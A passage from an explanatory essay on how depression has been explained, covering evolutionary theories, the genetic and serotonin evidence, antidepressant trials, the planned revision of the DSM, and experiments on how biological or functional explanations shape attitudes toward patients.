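The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle made the most systematic case against the view that depression is useful. He distinguished it from the more modest view that low mood is useful and depression is low mood gone wrong. In *Evolutionary origins of depression* (2004), he listed four marks of an adaptation: genetic differences between people in the trait are small, the trait is well designed, the right circumstances trigger it, and people who lack it do worse. He argued that depression has none of these marks. It is partly inherited, it recurs, and it impairs thinking.

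Recurrence is a serious difficulty for the view that depression is an adaptation. If depression solved the problem that caused it, people should not have repeated episodes, and life events are less closely linked to later episodes than to first ones. Suicide is even harder to reconcile with this view. In Hagen's model, the risk of self-harm is part of what makes a grievance credible to others, but several evolutionary researchers reply that ordinary sadness should be enough to bring help. Steven Hollon, a psychologist and leading researcher on cognitive behavioural therapy, at first "totally disagreed" with Andrews and Thomson but later became their co-author. He says in Scientific American's *Evolution Could Explain Why Psychotherapy May Work for Depression* that he still doubts their theory covers psychotic depression. He also accepts that any evolved mechanism can break down.

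The idea that rumination helps solve problems also has critics. *Brooding and neuroticism are strongly interrelated manifestations of the phenome of depression* cites research in which brooding, a passive fixation on distress, predicted later depression, with less evidence that reflecting on one's problems did. *In the here and now* cites studies in which depressed people were worse than others at solving interpersonal problems, the kind rumination is supposed to solve. A critic in Psychiatric Times mocked an experiment in which volunteers traded imaginary currency while listening to sad music. The complaint was fair, because a few minutes of sadness in a laboratory reveal little about major depression.

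Andrews and Thomson's best reply, like Brüne's, is to compare depression to fever. Fever disrupts work and sex, so it would count as a disorder under the DSM's requirement of distress or impairment. They also argue that mild and severe depression differ only in degree, so a function for one should extend to the other. This argument is weaker, because blood pressure also varies by degree, yet very high blood pressure kills people.

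To settle such cases, Jerome Wakefield proposed defining a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. Some mechanism must be failing to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure must harm the person. An ordinary fever is unpleasant but isn't a disorder, because no mechanism has failed. A failure that harms no one isn't a disorder either. In *Disordered doctors or rational rats?*, Andrews, Maslej and colleagues (2020) accept this definition and conclude that researchers must find out what the mechanism does when it works before they can show that depression is a malfunction.

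Wakefield's definition underlies the argument he made with Horwitz that psychiatrists mistake normal sadness for illness. They could point to high rates of depression and to its presence in every society that researchers had examined closely. In one New Zealand study, 37 percent of young people had met the criteria for major depression by the age of 21. Frequency alone proves little, since tooth decay is common too, though it is hard to believe that over a third of a healthy young population had a broken mood system. Better evidence is that people tend to do well after mild, brief depressions that follow a loss.

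The definition also depends on knowing the function of low mood, and the four accounts disagree about that. Suppose Sally has accepted her lower position but still has no plan for finding work. By Price's account, her low mood has outlasted its purpose and may be a dysfunction. By Andrews and Thomson's, it still has a purpose because she has not solved her problem. Andrews and Thomson allow that depression may have several functions, which is plausible, but then almost any episode could serve one of them. Until tests can distinguish between the accounts, a clinician cannot use the harmful dysfunction definition to determine whether Sally has a disorder.

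Even if depression had a known function, that would not settle how to treat it. Doctors lower fevers although fever has a function, and couples use contraception despite an evolved drive to reproduce. Hollon and his co-authors point out that natural selection favours the spread of genes, which may not benefit the person carrying them.

### A trial of evolutionary therapy

Psychologists turned these ideas into a treatment. In a trial published in 2020, they randomly assigned 97 people with depression to standard cognitive therapy or to a version that added evolutionary ideas. Both groups improved, and their depressive symptoms over time did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The evolutionary group took up more social and enjoyable activities and became less avoidant, but these advantages had mostly faded three months later.

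With about 50 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and standard cognitive therapy is hard to outperform. Clearly better results would not have proved the theory either, because a talking therapy, like a drug, may relieve depression without correcting its cause. Hollon has proposed a more informative trial in Vietnam, which would compare how patients fare after treatment with cognitive therapy, antidepressants or Chinese herbal medicine ends. Patients who recover with cognitive therapy relapse less often than those who recover on antidepressants and then stop taking them. Either the therapy protects against relapse, or the drugs prolong the underlying episode, as Andrews's theory implies. Comparing both groups with the herbal group could show which explanation is right, but nobody had run the trial when Hollon described it.

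### Why the two accounts lost ground

Weak evidence largely explains why evolutionary accounts stayed at the margin. Four theories fitted the same facts and had seldom been tested, so psychiatrists had no strong reason to change their practice. Weak evidence does not explain why the social account lost ground. By 1986 Brown and Harris had found a large effect, and several independent studies had replicated it. That was more support than Schildkraut had claimed for his hypothesis. If the outcome had depended on evidence about causes, the social explanation should have gained ground in the 1980s.

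The social account lacked a remedy that medicine could deliver. Companies could not patent a confidant, a nursery place or a job for Tom, the laid-off machinist, and patients could not claim them on health insurance. Cuts to American social research in the early 1980s made matters worse, but Brown and Harris's account also failed to displace the medical one in Britain, where they worked.

Cognitive behavioural therapy succeeded with no patent and a psychological theory of depression, which suggests that the lack of a drug was not decisive. A therapist can deliver it to one patient with one diagnosis in a fixed number of sessions, and researchers can test it against a pill. Social support for a whole neighbourhood is hard to deliver in a clinic or test in a standard trial. Evolutionary accounts had a different problem, because the treatment they recommended was largely cognitive therapy, which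 clinicians already had and could use without accepting the evolutionary explanation.

Both accounts were also missing from the books that psychiatrists used. DSM-III had left life events other than bereavement out of its criteria for depression. Rohde (2001), in *The relevance of hierarchies, territories, defeat for depression in humans*, noted that neither the DSM-IV nor the World Health Organization's ICD-10 mentioned hierarchical or territorial behaviour. Nesse recalled in 80,000 Hours' *Randy Nesse on why evolution left us so vulnerable to depression* that when he looked in his psychiatry textbook to learn what emotions are for, he found that its chapter on emotions was a page and a half long. He said a medical textbook would spend a hundred pages on how the heart works before discussing heart disease. Nesse (2023), in *Evolutionary psychiatry*, still complained that psychiatry used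 "only one half of biology".

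## 2000 to 2026: the biological evidence is tested and the model stays

After 2000, researchers obtained samples large enough to test biological claims about depression. Their results bear on whether a shortage of serotonin causes depression, whether biology matters in depression at all, and whether antidepressants work. Many psychiatrists now answer no to the first question and yes to the other two. That position is consistent, but public debate has often treated an answer to one question as an answer to all three.

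### A gene for vulnerability to stress

Brown and Harris had found that four in five women in serious trouble did not become depressed, and they looked for the reason in the women's marriages, jobs and childhoods. In *Influence of life stress on depression*, Caspi, Sugden and colleagues (2003) looked for a reason in the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that returns serotonin to nerve cells and that SSRIs block. People inherit a short or a long version of the gene from each parent, and cells with the short version make less of the protein.

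The team studied 847 New Zealanders whom researchers had followed since age three. At 26, the participants reported any depression in the past year and any stressful events since they turned 21, such as losing a job or a home. The gene by itself made no difference. But among people with four or more stressful events, 33 percent of those with at least one short version had been depressed, compared with 17 percent of those with two long versions. The pattern did not appear for depression at 18 or 21, before the events happened. This suggests the events were not merely a sign of an inherited tendency to depression.

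The finding gave both biology and hardship a part in depression, and by July 2018 other researchers had cited it more than 8,000 times. However, its most striking comparison included only 29 participants who had two long versions and four or more stressful events. Five of them, or 17 percent, were depressed. If five more had been, the difference would have disappeared. The main analysis used the whole group, and its result for symptoms reached statistical significance, but its result for diagnosed depression narrowly missed it.

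Hundreds of similar studies followed. Researchers chose a "candidate" gene because a theory suggested it mattered, then tested it in a small sample. *Major Depressive Disorder*, a 2022 review, counts more than 1,500 studies of over 200 candidate genes, with conflicting results. A survey of studies that combined a gene with an environmental stress found a median sample of 345 people. Ninety-six percent of the first reports of an effect were statistically significant, compared with 27 percent of the attempts to repeat one. Such a gap is likely when journals publish exciting results and researchers leave disappointing ones unpublished.

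Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the 18 most studied candidate genes for depression with data on 621,214 people. They registered their main analyses in advance, tried eight measures of depression and several kinds of hardship, and set a lenient threshold to avoid missing an effect. No combination of gene and hardship passed it. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes. The serotonin transporter gene had no detectable effect, either alone or in people who had suffered abuse as children.

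Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely to detect the genes' effects. To test this, Border's team simulated a study that assigned half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma at random. Even with that much error, a sample as large as theirs would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for small studies to find. The team concluded that the earlier positive results were false.

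But people who reported physical or sexual abuse in childhood had about 1.7 times the odds of depression. They were reporting from memory, and depressed people may remember more abuse, so the true figure could be lower. Still, although the study was designed to test genes, it found strong support for a social cause and none for the gene that was supposed to explain who was vulnerable to hardship.

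An expert panel convened by the NIMH recommended that researchers abandon candidate gene studies of this kind. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a June 2026 review of exercise research, still discussed candidate genes, though it warned that any single common variant was unlikely to have a large and repeatable effect.

### Hundreds of tiny effects

Genetic research on depression succeeded once researchers stopped guessing which genes mattered. Genome-wide studies compare millions of points in the DNA of people with and without a condition, and accept only differences that chance is very unlikely to produce. The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, an international research network, combined data on 688,808 people with depression and over 4.3 million without it. Its report, *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), links depression to variants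 in 635 regions of the genome, nearly half of them new.

Each variant has a very small effect. Matthew Keller, the senior author of the candidate gene study, had already said in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that depression is heritable but that very many variants contribute to it. Twin studies attribute about 37 percent of the differences in people's risk to genes. The common variants in the consortium's study account for 8.4 percent, and a score that adds up a person's known variants explains at most 5.8 percent.

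The score is better at sorting groups than individuals. Among people of European ancestry, the 10 percent with the highest scores had almost five times the odds of depression of the 10 percent with the lowest. But if a researcher picked one depressed person and one healthy person at random, the depressed person would have the higher score only about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In the largest group of African ancestry, the score did not predict depression at all. A doctor could not use it to predict whether Sally, the unemployed patient, would become depressed, or to explain why she had.

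These results answer the second question. Biology matters, and the variants are linked to particular genes, including some active in nerve cells and some for proteins that antidepressants act on. But the results favour the biomedical model over the social one less than they may seem to, because a variant might raise the risk of depression by altering mood directly or by making a person more likely to lose a job, or more hurt by losing one. The consortium's cases were also varied. Only 4 percent of the European data came from clinical interviews, and most of the rest came from medical records and self-reported diagnoses.

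### Six tests of the serotonin hypothesis

In July 2022 Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues published *The serotonin theory of depression*, an umbrella review of the main research on whether depressed people have too little serotonin. An umbrella review summarises existing reviews instead of individual experiments, though this one also included some large single analyses. The researchers used 17 studies on six lines of evidence and rated how certain each line was.

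| Line of evidence | Expected if low serotonin causes depression | Result (people in the largest analysis) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown product of serotonin in spinal fluid | Less of it | No difference (1,002) | Moderate |
| A receptor that can restrain serotonin release | More of it | Less, or no difference (561) | Very low |
| Serotonin transporter in the brain | More of it | Somewhat less in some regions (1,845) | Very low |
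| Lowering serotonin through diet | Mood falls | No effect in most healthy volunteers (566) | Very low |
| Transporter gene | A link with depression | None (115,257) | High |
| Transporter gene combined with stress | A link with depression | None (115,249) | High |

The first line of research also covered serotonin in the blood. Depressed women had slightly lower levels, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and antidepressant use appeared to explain it. Moncrieff and her colleagues concluded that there was no convincing evidence that lower serotonin causes or even accompanies depression. Readers had downloaded the review more than a million times by June 2023, according to King's College London's *A response to “The serotonin theory of depression”* (2023).

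Thirty-five researchers, including Jauhar and Arnone, responded in *A leaky umbrella has little value* (2023). They objected that the reviewers had devised their own certainty ratings and added them after registering their plan. They also dismissed testing depression through a single gene as antiquated. That criticism matters because the review's most certain results were about one gene. When hundreds of variants each contribute a little, finding no link between one of them and depression is weak evidence about serotonin. The gene was also a poor test because its short version, which researchers had blamed for depression, should leave more serotonin between nerve cells.

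The best evidence for serotonin's role in depression comes from diet experiments. Volunteers take a drink that contains various amino acids but no tryptophan, which should reduce their serotonin production within hours. In people who had recovered from depression and were no longer taking antidepressants, mood dropped by an average of 1.9 standard deviations, a very large effect. Without one unusual study, the drop was 1.06, which is still large. The reviewers included the 1.9 figure in a table but understated it in the text, writing that depressed patients showed "slightly greater" reductions in mood. However, the estimate came from only 97 people, and several of the studies came from the same research group.

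Moncrieff (2023), in *Contradictory responses to our review of serotonin and depression*, replied that most patients in these experiments had taken antidepressants at some time. Past treatment might have changed their brains so that a fall in serotonin affected them more. If so, the sensitivity would be a result of treatment rather than a cause of depression. Moncrieff also argued that the real test is whether the drink causes depression in people who have never had it, and everyone agrees that it does not. This is strong evidence that low serotonin alone does not cause depression, but it could still contribute in people who are already vulnerable.

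Brain scans are harder to interpret, because the same scans fit either too much serotonin or too little. The reviewers took a lower level of one receptor as a sign of more serotonin activity, because that receptor can restrain serotonin's release. Jauhar and colleagues pointed out that most receptors of this type are on the cells that receive the signal, where fewer receptors would mean a weaker signal. Fewer transporters could mean that more serotonin stays between cells, or that there are fewer serotonin cells.

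A newer method measures how much serotonin the brain releases after a dose of amphetamine. In one study, 17 people with depression released less than healthy volunteers did. But Hlavinka (2026), in *Serotonin’s Role in Mental Health Is More Complex than We Thought*, notes that many of the 17 also had Parkinson's disease, which could have affected the result.

The two sides still argue, but they disagree about less than their tone suggests. Moncrieff's team called their reply *The serotonin hypothesis of depression: both long discarded and still supported?* (2023), because some critics had said that psychiatrists gave up the theory long ago while others defended a version of it. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab wrote in *Dummies Guide to “The British Professor Leading the Controversial Backlash Against Antidepressants”* that researchers had known for decades that the crude version was unsupported,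 but that a wider role for serotonin remained unsettled. In *Wishful thinking dressed up in scientific terminology*, Moncrieff (2025) granted that Aftab was "technically correct" to call this an open problem, because nobody can prove a negative. Philip Cowen, who had signed the reply to the review, told Hlavinka that serotonin probably plays a role but is "not the main factor". In August 2026, *Dietary Tryptophan Allocation in Depression* similarly concluded that serotonin matters clinically but that the evidence counts against a single deficit.

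These researchers disagree about whether serotonin contributes to some people's depression, and the existing experiments are too small and indirect to settle the question. None of them defends the simple claim made in drug companies' advertisements.

### Whether antidepressants work

Trials can measure the benefit of antidepressants directly, whatever the theory behind them. The largest meta-analysis, which Andrea Cipriani and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2018, combined 522 trials of 21 antidepressants with 116,477 patients. All 21 drugs did better than placebo. The average advantage was 0.3 standard deviations, so a typical patient on a drug ended up better off than about 62 percent of the patients on placebo. Most of the trials lasted about eight weeks, so they provide little evidence about the effects of taking the drugs for years.

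Four years later Marc Stone of the FDA and colleagues analysed individual patient records from 232 trials that companies had submitted to the agency. On a depression scale from 0 to 52, patients improved by an average of 9.8 points on a drug and 8.0 on placebo. Individual patients could still differ widely from these averages, and Stone's team estimated that about 15 percent benefited substantially from the drug beyond any placebo effect. *Rethinking Serotonin in Depression* (Sheppert, 2026) describes the benefit as modest overall and greater in severe depression than in mild or moderate cases.

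Moncrieff considers the difference marginal and doubts that it comes from any effect on the cause of depression. The drugs may dull emotions in general, or patients may notice side effects, guess they are on the real drug and feel more hopeful. In Psychiatric News' *Finding a Balance in the Chemical Imbalance Theory* (2023), Moncrieff compared the possible dulling to the effect of alcohol, which changes how people feel without correcting a deficiency. The psychiatrist James Murrough answered in the same article that not knowing how antidepressants work does not mean they don't work. He pointed out that Prozac raises serotonin between nerve cells within 30 minutes but takes weeks to relieve symptoms, so something unknown must happen in between.

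Murrough is right that the trials do not depend on the serotonin hypothesis, but the mechanism could still matter to a patient, as Moncrieff argues. Sally might accept a drug that corrects a deficiency but hesitate over one that dulls her feelings, even if both lowered her depression score by two points. The trials show that antidepressants work better than placebo on average, but they do not show which of these effects the drugs have, or whether Sally would be among the 15 percent.

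### Insel's break with the DSM

Thomas Insel, a leading biological psychiatrist who directed the NIMH from 2002 to 2015, also attacked the official diagnosis. In April 2013, a few weeks before DSM-5 appeared, he wrote on the institute's website that the manual lacked validity and that the NIMH would move its research away from its categories. He compared diagnosing mental disorders by their symptoms to classifying illnesses by the type of chest pain. The institute wanted researchers to study functions such as fear or the response to reward, whatever the patient's diagnosis, and to trace them to brain circuits and genes.

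Insel agreed with Horwitz and Wakefield that the DSM lacked validity, but he wanted diagnosis to take more account of the brain rather than the patient's circumstances. His break with the DSM reduced the checklist's influence on research but gave the social explanation no more support.

In 2017, Insel told *Wired* that he had spent 13 years promoting the neuroscience and genetics of mental disorders, at a cost of perhaps $20 billion. He said this work had produced many good papers, but he did not think it had reduced suicide or hospital stays, or helped more people recover. In his 2022 book *Healing*, quoted by Harrington, he called the scientific progress stunning but noted that the suicide rate had risen 33 percent while researchers studied the risk factors for suicide.

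These outcomes are a harsh standard for judging a research programme. Suicide rates also depend on guns, drugs, jobs and access to care, and basic research can take decades to produce a treatment. No one can know what the NIMH would have achieved by spending the same money on social research. But Insel's account is more credible because he had chosen the priorities and had good reason to defend them. It is also good evidence of what the institute emphasised throughout those years.

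### What stayed in place

The diagnosis of depression hardly changed while researchers tested theories of its biology. Clinicians in 2026 still look for five of nine symptoms, as they did in 1987. Antidepressants also remained common. *Is the serotonin hypothesis dead?* (Borgogna and Aita, 2022) cites an estimate that 13 percent of people in the United States had taken an SSRI in the past 30 days, but the federal survey behind this figure, from 2015 to 2018, covered only adults and counted all antidepressants. In a 2023 federal survey, about 11 percent of adults said they took prescription medication for depression. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures do not show a decline.

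In February 2025, the Trump administration began investigating SSRIs and other psychiatric treatments. According to Hlavinka, the investigation seems to concern the drugs' supposed dangers, not the role of serotonin. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has exaggerated how addictive antidepressants are and falsely linked them to violence.

The biomedical model survived partly because it never depended on a single chemical. As confidence in the serotonin hypothesis fell, researchers turned to the brain's ability to form new connections, to inflammation and to gut bacteria. This was reasonable, since the failure of one biological theory does not refute the others, and the genome-wide studies give researchers good grounds to keep looking. But because researchers could always turn to another mechanism, no single result could have displaced the model. Clinicians also had a practical reason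 to keep prescribing the drugs, which helped some patients whatever the mechanism.

### A manual with room for context

On 28 January 2026 the APA published its plans for the next manual, which it summarised in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). A committee led by the psychiatrist Maria Oquendo proposed a new name, the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*, which would keep the initials. The committee also wants to end the neutrality about causes that DSM-III adopted in 1980, and is considering a statement that biology, environment and the interaction between them are key determinants of mental disorders. Clinicians would record four kinds of information. For Sally, the record might look like this:

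| Part of the assessment | What a clinician might record for Sally |
|---|---|
| Context, functioning and quality of life | A year without work, lost income, trouble with daily tasks |
| Biological factors | Nothing yet, for lack of a validated test |
| Diagnosis | Major depressive disorder, with its severity |
| Features common to many disorders | Anxiety, if she also worries about her rent |

The biological entry would stay empty for most patients for now. Aftab, who reviewed the plans in *The Future DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), reports that the committee considers no biological marker accurate enough yet for routine psychiatric diagnosis, except in Alzheimer's disease, though it sees some promising candidates. About 27 percent of depressed patients have raised levels of a blood protein that signals inflammation, and they seem to respond better to certain other antidepressants than to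 SSRIs. Another group, about a quarter of patients, has reduced activity in brain regions that control attention and thought. These patients respond poorly to SSRIs but benefit from cognitive behavioural therapy or magnetic stimulation of the brain. If that result holds up, doctors could use brain scans to help decide when to prescribe talking therapy.

Recording Sally's unemployment would give the social explanation a firmer place in the manual than it has had since 1980. But it would not bring back the old question of whether her reaction is proportionate to her loss. One proposal would give more intensive help to patients who meet the same criteria but face more hardship. Sally could then receive more treatment because she lost her job, whereas for Horwitz and Wakefield that loss could be a reason to say she has no disorder.

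Clinicians may also ignore the new entries. DSM-III had a separate scale for stressful events, and DSM-5 put its measures of severity and daily functioning in a section that many readers considered optional. This time, the committee wants functioning and quality of life to be essential parts of diagnosis. It concedes that many health systems don't routinely collect information on patients' circumstances, and that a simple checklist could become a token gesture.

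Aftab welcomes much of the plan but calls the lack of a section on psychological factors "an inexcusable oversight". A clinician could record Sally's income and brain activity but would have no set place for her habits of thought or ways of coping, which therapists use to plan treatment. Aftab also wants the manual to explain its thresholds and link each part of the assessment to treatment. Otherwise, he argues, clinicians will have little reason to complete the assessment.

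Other specialists disagree about the place of biology. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the 'bible' of psychiatry, unveiled* (2026), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María warned that too much emphasis on biological markers could further medicalize ordinary distress. The psychiatrist Eduard Vieta, who worked on DSM-5, replied to such critics that their objections are partly ideological and deny neurobiology. He recalled that many of the proposed changes had come up in 2007 and 2008, and that DSM-5 had adopted few of them in full. The new plans are still proposals, and the APA had no publication date for the next edition when it presented them.

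## What biological explanations do to patients and clinicians: experiments up to 2026

In a 2006 survey, Americans who held a biological view of depression were more likely to expect violence from a depressed person, but the survey could not show that the view caused the expectation. Experiments can test this because researchers decide at random who hears which explanation. Typically, volunteers read a short story about someone like Sally, the unemployed patient. Some read that her depression comes from her genes or brain chemistry, while others get a different explanation, often one about her life. Everyone then answers the same questions about her.

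### Less blame and less hope

*The 'side effects' of medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013) combined 28 experiments on attitudes to people with psychological problems. Biological explanations reduced blame by 0.32 standard deviations and increased pessimism about recovery by 0.26. The average participant who heard a biological explanation was less inclined to blame than about 63 percent of the comparison group, and more pessimistic than about 60 percent. Biological explanations also made people with psychological problems seem slightly more dangerous, though journals' preference for positive results may account for that. The explanations had no consistent effect on participants' willingness to have contact with them.

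Haslam and Kvaale later explained these results with a "mixed-blessings" model, which Loughman and Haslam summarise in *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder* (2018). If people think Sally's depression comes from her brain chemistry, they blame her less, because they don't think she can simply stop being depressed. But people also tend to believe that members of a category share a hidden, fixed essence. If they think of her brain chemistry that way, they see Sally as a different kind of person from them who will not change. A biological cause does not justify that conclusion, since brains change with experience and many bodily illnesses clear up completely.

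Loughman and Haslam then analysed seven experiments on brain explanations, leaving out genetic ones. These explanations increased pessimism, perceived danger and the desire to keep a distance. They did not reliably reduce blame, but only four experiments measured it, and the result was compatible with anything from a large drop to a modest rise. That range includes the drop that Kvaale and colleagues found, so brain explanations may still reduce blame.

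In a survey described in Rutgers' *Depression viewed differently when thought be biological*, people who believed more strongly in biological causes thought depression was more severe and longer lasting, but they were also more optimistic about treatment. By contrast, *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder*, a review, reports that hospital patients with elevated symptoms who believed in biological causes expected slightly less from their treatment. Both findings are correlations, and expectations may depend on which treatment people have in mind.

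### Clinicians' empathy

Lebowitz and Ahn (2014), in *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians’ empathy*, tested American psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other mental health clinicians in three studies, with 132, 105 and 106 participants. In the first two, each clinician read about four imaginary patients, two for each of two disorders. In each pair, one patient's disorder was explained by genes and the brain, and the other's by life history. The clinicians then rated how well words such as "warm", "compassionate" and "sympathetic" described their feelings towards each patient.

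In the first two studies, clinicians felt less empathy when they read biological explanations. The first study covered schizophrenia and social phobia, and the second covered depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. The effect appeared in both medical doctors and other clinicians. In the third study, every explanation combined biological and non-biological causes in a ratio of four to one, with either kind in the majority. Clinicians still felt less empathy when most of the causes were biological.

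Clinicians also expected less from psychotherapy when a disorder was explained biologically and, except for schizophrenia, more from medication. Schroder and colleagues note that the two treatments work about equally well in most cases of depression, so these expectations could steer patients away from psychotherapy that would help them.

Every patient description the clinicians read included an explanation, so it is unclear whether biological explanations lowered their empathy or life histories raised it. Either way, a clinician who hears mostly about Sally's genes will probably feel less for her than one who hears about her lost job. Only 13 to 17 percent of the invited clinicians took part, and they may not be typical.

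Lebowitz and Ahn did not measure blame, which might have fallen as it did in other experiments. They cite a study in which trial judges gave shorter sentences to a convict whose psychopathy was explained biologically. They suggest that clinicians may not see blaming people as part of their job. If so, a reason not to blame a patient would make little difference to them.

### Depression as a signal

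If the disease message discourages people, another message might do better. Schroder and Devendorf (2023), in *Framing depression as a functional signal, not a disease*, tested one that drew on evolutionary accounts of low mood. Their 877 participants were American adults who thought they had probably or definitely been depressed at some time. None had received psychotherapy or medication from a psychiatric specialist.

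The participants imagined that they were currently depressed and had an online appointment with a psychologist, who appeared in a series of videos. One group heard that depression was a disease like cancer or diabetes, with biological, behavioural and environmental risk factors. The other heard that it was a signal that something in their life needed more attention. *The surprising psychological benefits of framing depression as a functional signal* (Dolan, 2024) reports that both sets of videos told viewers they were not at fault. This comparison was a harder test of the signal message than comparing it with a purely biological one.

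The researchers counted three of their six predictions as successes. People in the signal group reported less self-stigma, such as avoiding others because of a mental illness, but the difference was only 0.15 standard deviations. They also agreed more that depression can be useful, which mainly shows that they had taken in the videos. The third success was a stronger belief in one's ability to overcome depression, but Awais Aftab points out in *The impact of framing depression as a functional signal* that this difference was significant only for the positively worded questions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far they thought depression could change, how responsible they felt for it, or whether they would seek treatment. Most of the benefit was among women.

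Aftab objects that the signal message treats all depression as the same. He quotes Randolph Nesse's impression that about a third of depressed patients have low mood that somewhat suits their situation, another third react far too strongly to a real situation, and the rest have abnormal mood regulation. If this is roughly right, the signal message would mislead many psychiatric patients. A reader with bipolar disorder commented on Aftab's article that it helped to think of a mild depression as chemistry that would soon shift. The reader's life was going well, and asking what the depression meant would have led them to look for something wrong with it. For such a patient, the disease message may be more hopeful.

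A later trial, with 1,221 relatives of people with depression, compared a message describing depression as a signal with a purely biological one. *Comparing biogenetic with functional descriptions of depression* (2025) reports no significant difference on 12 of the 17 outcomes. Where outcomes differed, relatives given the biological message showed less blame and less optimism about recovery, as in the experiments that Kvaale and colleagues combined.

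### Broken, or doing its job

The claim that depression is a chemical imbalance combines the idea that its cause is biological with the idea that something in the body has gone wrong. *Dissociable impacts of biological and functional framings of depression* (Kneeland et al., 2026) separated these ideas in three preregistered experiments. *New study shows the “chemical imbalance” theory of depression may hinder patient agency* (Petrova, 2026) describes the stories used in the experiments.

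In the first experiment, 296 adults read about Alex, a young woman seeking treatment for depression. A scan had shown that her amygdala, a part of the brain that processes emotion, was overactive. Half the participants read that it was firing constantly without any real threat, which meant something was wrong in her brain. The other half read that it was doing its job by signalling that her needs were not being met. The second group thought Alex was more likely to recover, more in control of her depression and less in need of long-term treatment. The first group thought she had a greater need for medication.

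In the second experiment, with 279 adults, the researchers replaced the scan with a blood test showing low serotonin. One version called this a chemical imbalance and a malfunction. The other explained that serotonin is supposed to drop when a person's needs are not met. Again, participants who read that the biology was working properly thought Alex had more control and rated her depression as less severe.

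In the third experiment, 148 adults each read four stories about depression. The cause was biological in two stories and environmental in the other two, such as moving to a new city and grieving for a friend. Each kind of cause was presented once as a dysfunction and once as a useful signal. Participants were more hopeful when depression was presented as a useful signal, whatever its cause. They supported psychotherapy notably less when the cause was a biological dysfunction. In all three experiments, participants expected medication to help more when depression was presented as a dysfunction.

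These results suggest that the word "broken" causes some of the harm that earlier researchers attributed to biological explanations. A doctor could give Sally a biological explanation without implying that her brain was defective, for example by telling her that it was reacting to a year without work.

One drawback of the more hopeful message was that participants who read it blamed Alex more. It may also make people slower to urge a friend to get help, if they come to think the depression is mild. Participants found the functional explanations slightly less believable, too. The researchers attributed this to decades of advertising that promoted the chemical imbalance explanation, but participants may have had good reason to doubt the functional explanations. Nobody has shown that serotonin falls in order to alert people to unmet needs, or that a shortage of it causes depression. The experiments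 measured how people react to these claims, but a doctor could not honestly present either one to a patient as fact.

The researchers advise clinicians who use the signal message to add words that discourage blame. This may work because people can separate responsibility for a problem from the ability to improve it. A cyclist knocked down by a car is not to blame for a broken leg, but can recover faster by doing the exercises. In the signal trial, where both groups heard that they were not at fault, the signal message did not make people feel more responsible for their depression.

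### An evolutionary talk for clinicians

A cluster-randomised trial published in 2026 tested an evolutionary explanation of anxiety on clinicians. Its results may not hold for depression. In 2023 and 2024, psychiatrists in the United Kingdom and Ireland gave half-hour talks at routine teaching sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each session, rather than each clinician, to one of two talks. One covered the genetics of anxiety, and the other presented anxiety as an evolved defence that, like a smoke detector, goes off too easily. Speakers saw only their own slides and did not know about the other talk.

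The final analysis included 171 clinicians, 101 from the evolutionary sessions and 70 from the genetic ones. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the evolutionary group had higher odds of giving a higher rating. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

| What clinicians rated | Odds ratio, evolutionary against genetic talk (95% interval) | Change after the evolutionary talk alone |
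|---|---|---|
| Patients' chances of recovery | 1.58 (0.71 to 3.46) | Probably up |
| Patients' willingness to share the diagnosis | 1.62 (0.88 to 2.97) | Up |
| The public's willingness to seek help | 1.79 (0.93 to 3.35) | Clearly up |
| Benefit of psychological and social treatment | 1.62 (0.84 to 3.10) | Probably slightly down |
| Usefulness of the talk for patients | 5.05 (2.46 to 10.28) | Asked only afterwards |
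| Usefulness of the talk for clinicians | 3.10 (1.62 to 5.81) | Asked only afterwards |

Clinicians found the evolutionary talk far more useful. The four attitude ratings also favored it, but their intervals all include 1. A joint analysis put the probability of some advantage at 96 to 98 percent for each attitude. This is encouraging, but the effects could be very small.

Part of the evolutionary talk's advantage came from harm done by the genetic talk. Ratings of psychological and social treatment probably fell a little after the evolutionary talk, but they fell further after the genetic one, which also lowered clinicians' confidence in combining medication with psychotherapy. After either talk, clinicians saw the symptoms of anxiety as harder to change, which does not fit well with their greater optimism about recovery.

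The usefulness ratings may partly reflect novelty. The syllabus for the main British qualification in psychiatry lists genetics as core knowledge but not evolution, so most of the audience had probably heard less about evolution. Some of the speakers had also come to the project through an evolutionary psychiatry event and may have spoken about evolution with more enthusiasm. The clinicians gave their ratings immediately after the talk, and the researchers did not check whether they later treated patients differently.

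### From short stories to real treatment

Most of these researchers asked for opinions within minutes of presenting a story, a video or a talk. A real patient hears an explanation while ill, perhaps several times and from a doctor they trust, and then starts a treatment that may or may not work. A patient might lose hope when she hears that her serotonin is low and regain it six weeks later because the drug has helped, but an experiment that ended after the first conversation would record only the loss of hope.

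Some evidence suggests that explanations matter to people in treatment. *Recovery from recurrent depression with mindfulness-based cognitive therapy and antidepressants* quotes patients who could not see how mindfulness would counteract a chemical imbalance. Other patients had hardly thought about how their pills worked. In an experiment in *Assessing and improving public mental health literacy concerning rTMS*, people who came to believe that a chemical imbalance had caused their depression found drugs more credible than talking therapy, while a control group found the two equally credible.

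Biological beliefs about depression may also affect how long people take antidepressants. PsyPost's *How believing in a chemical imbalance keeps patients on antidepressants longer* reports a survey in which people with these beliefs tended to take the drugs for longer, and longer use was associated with worse withdrawal symptoms. But the survey took place at a single point in time, so the effect might run the other way, with years of taking a daily pill persuading people that they have a chemical deficit.

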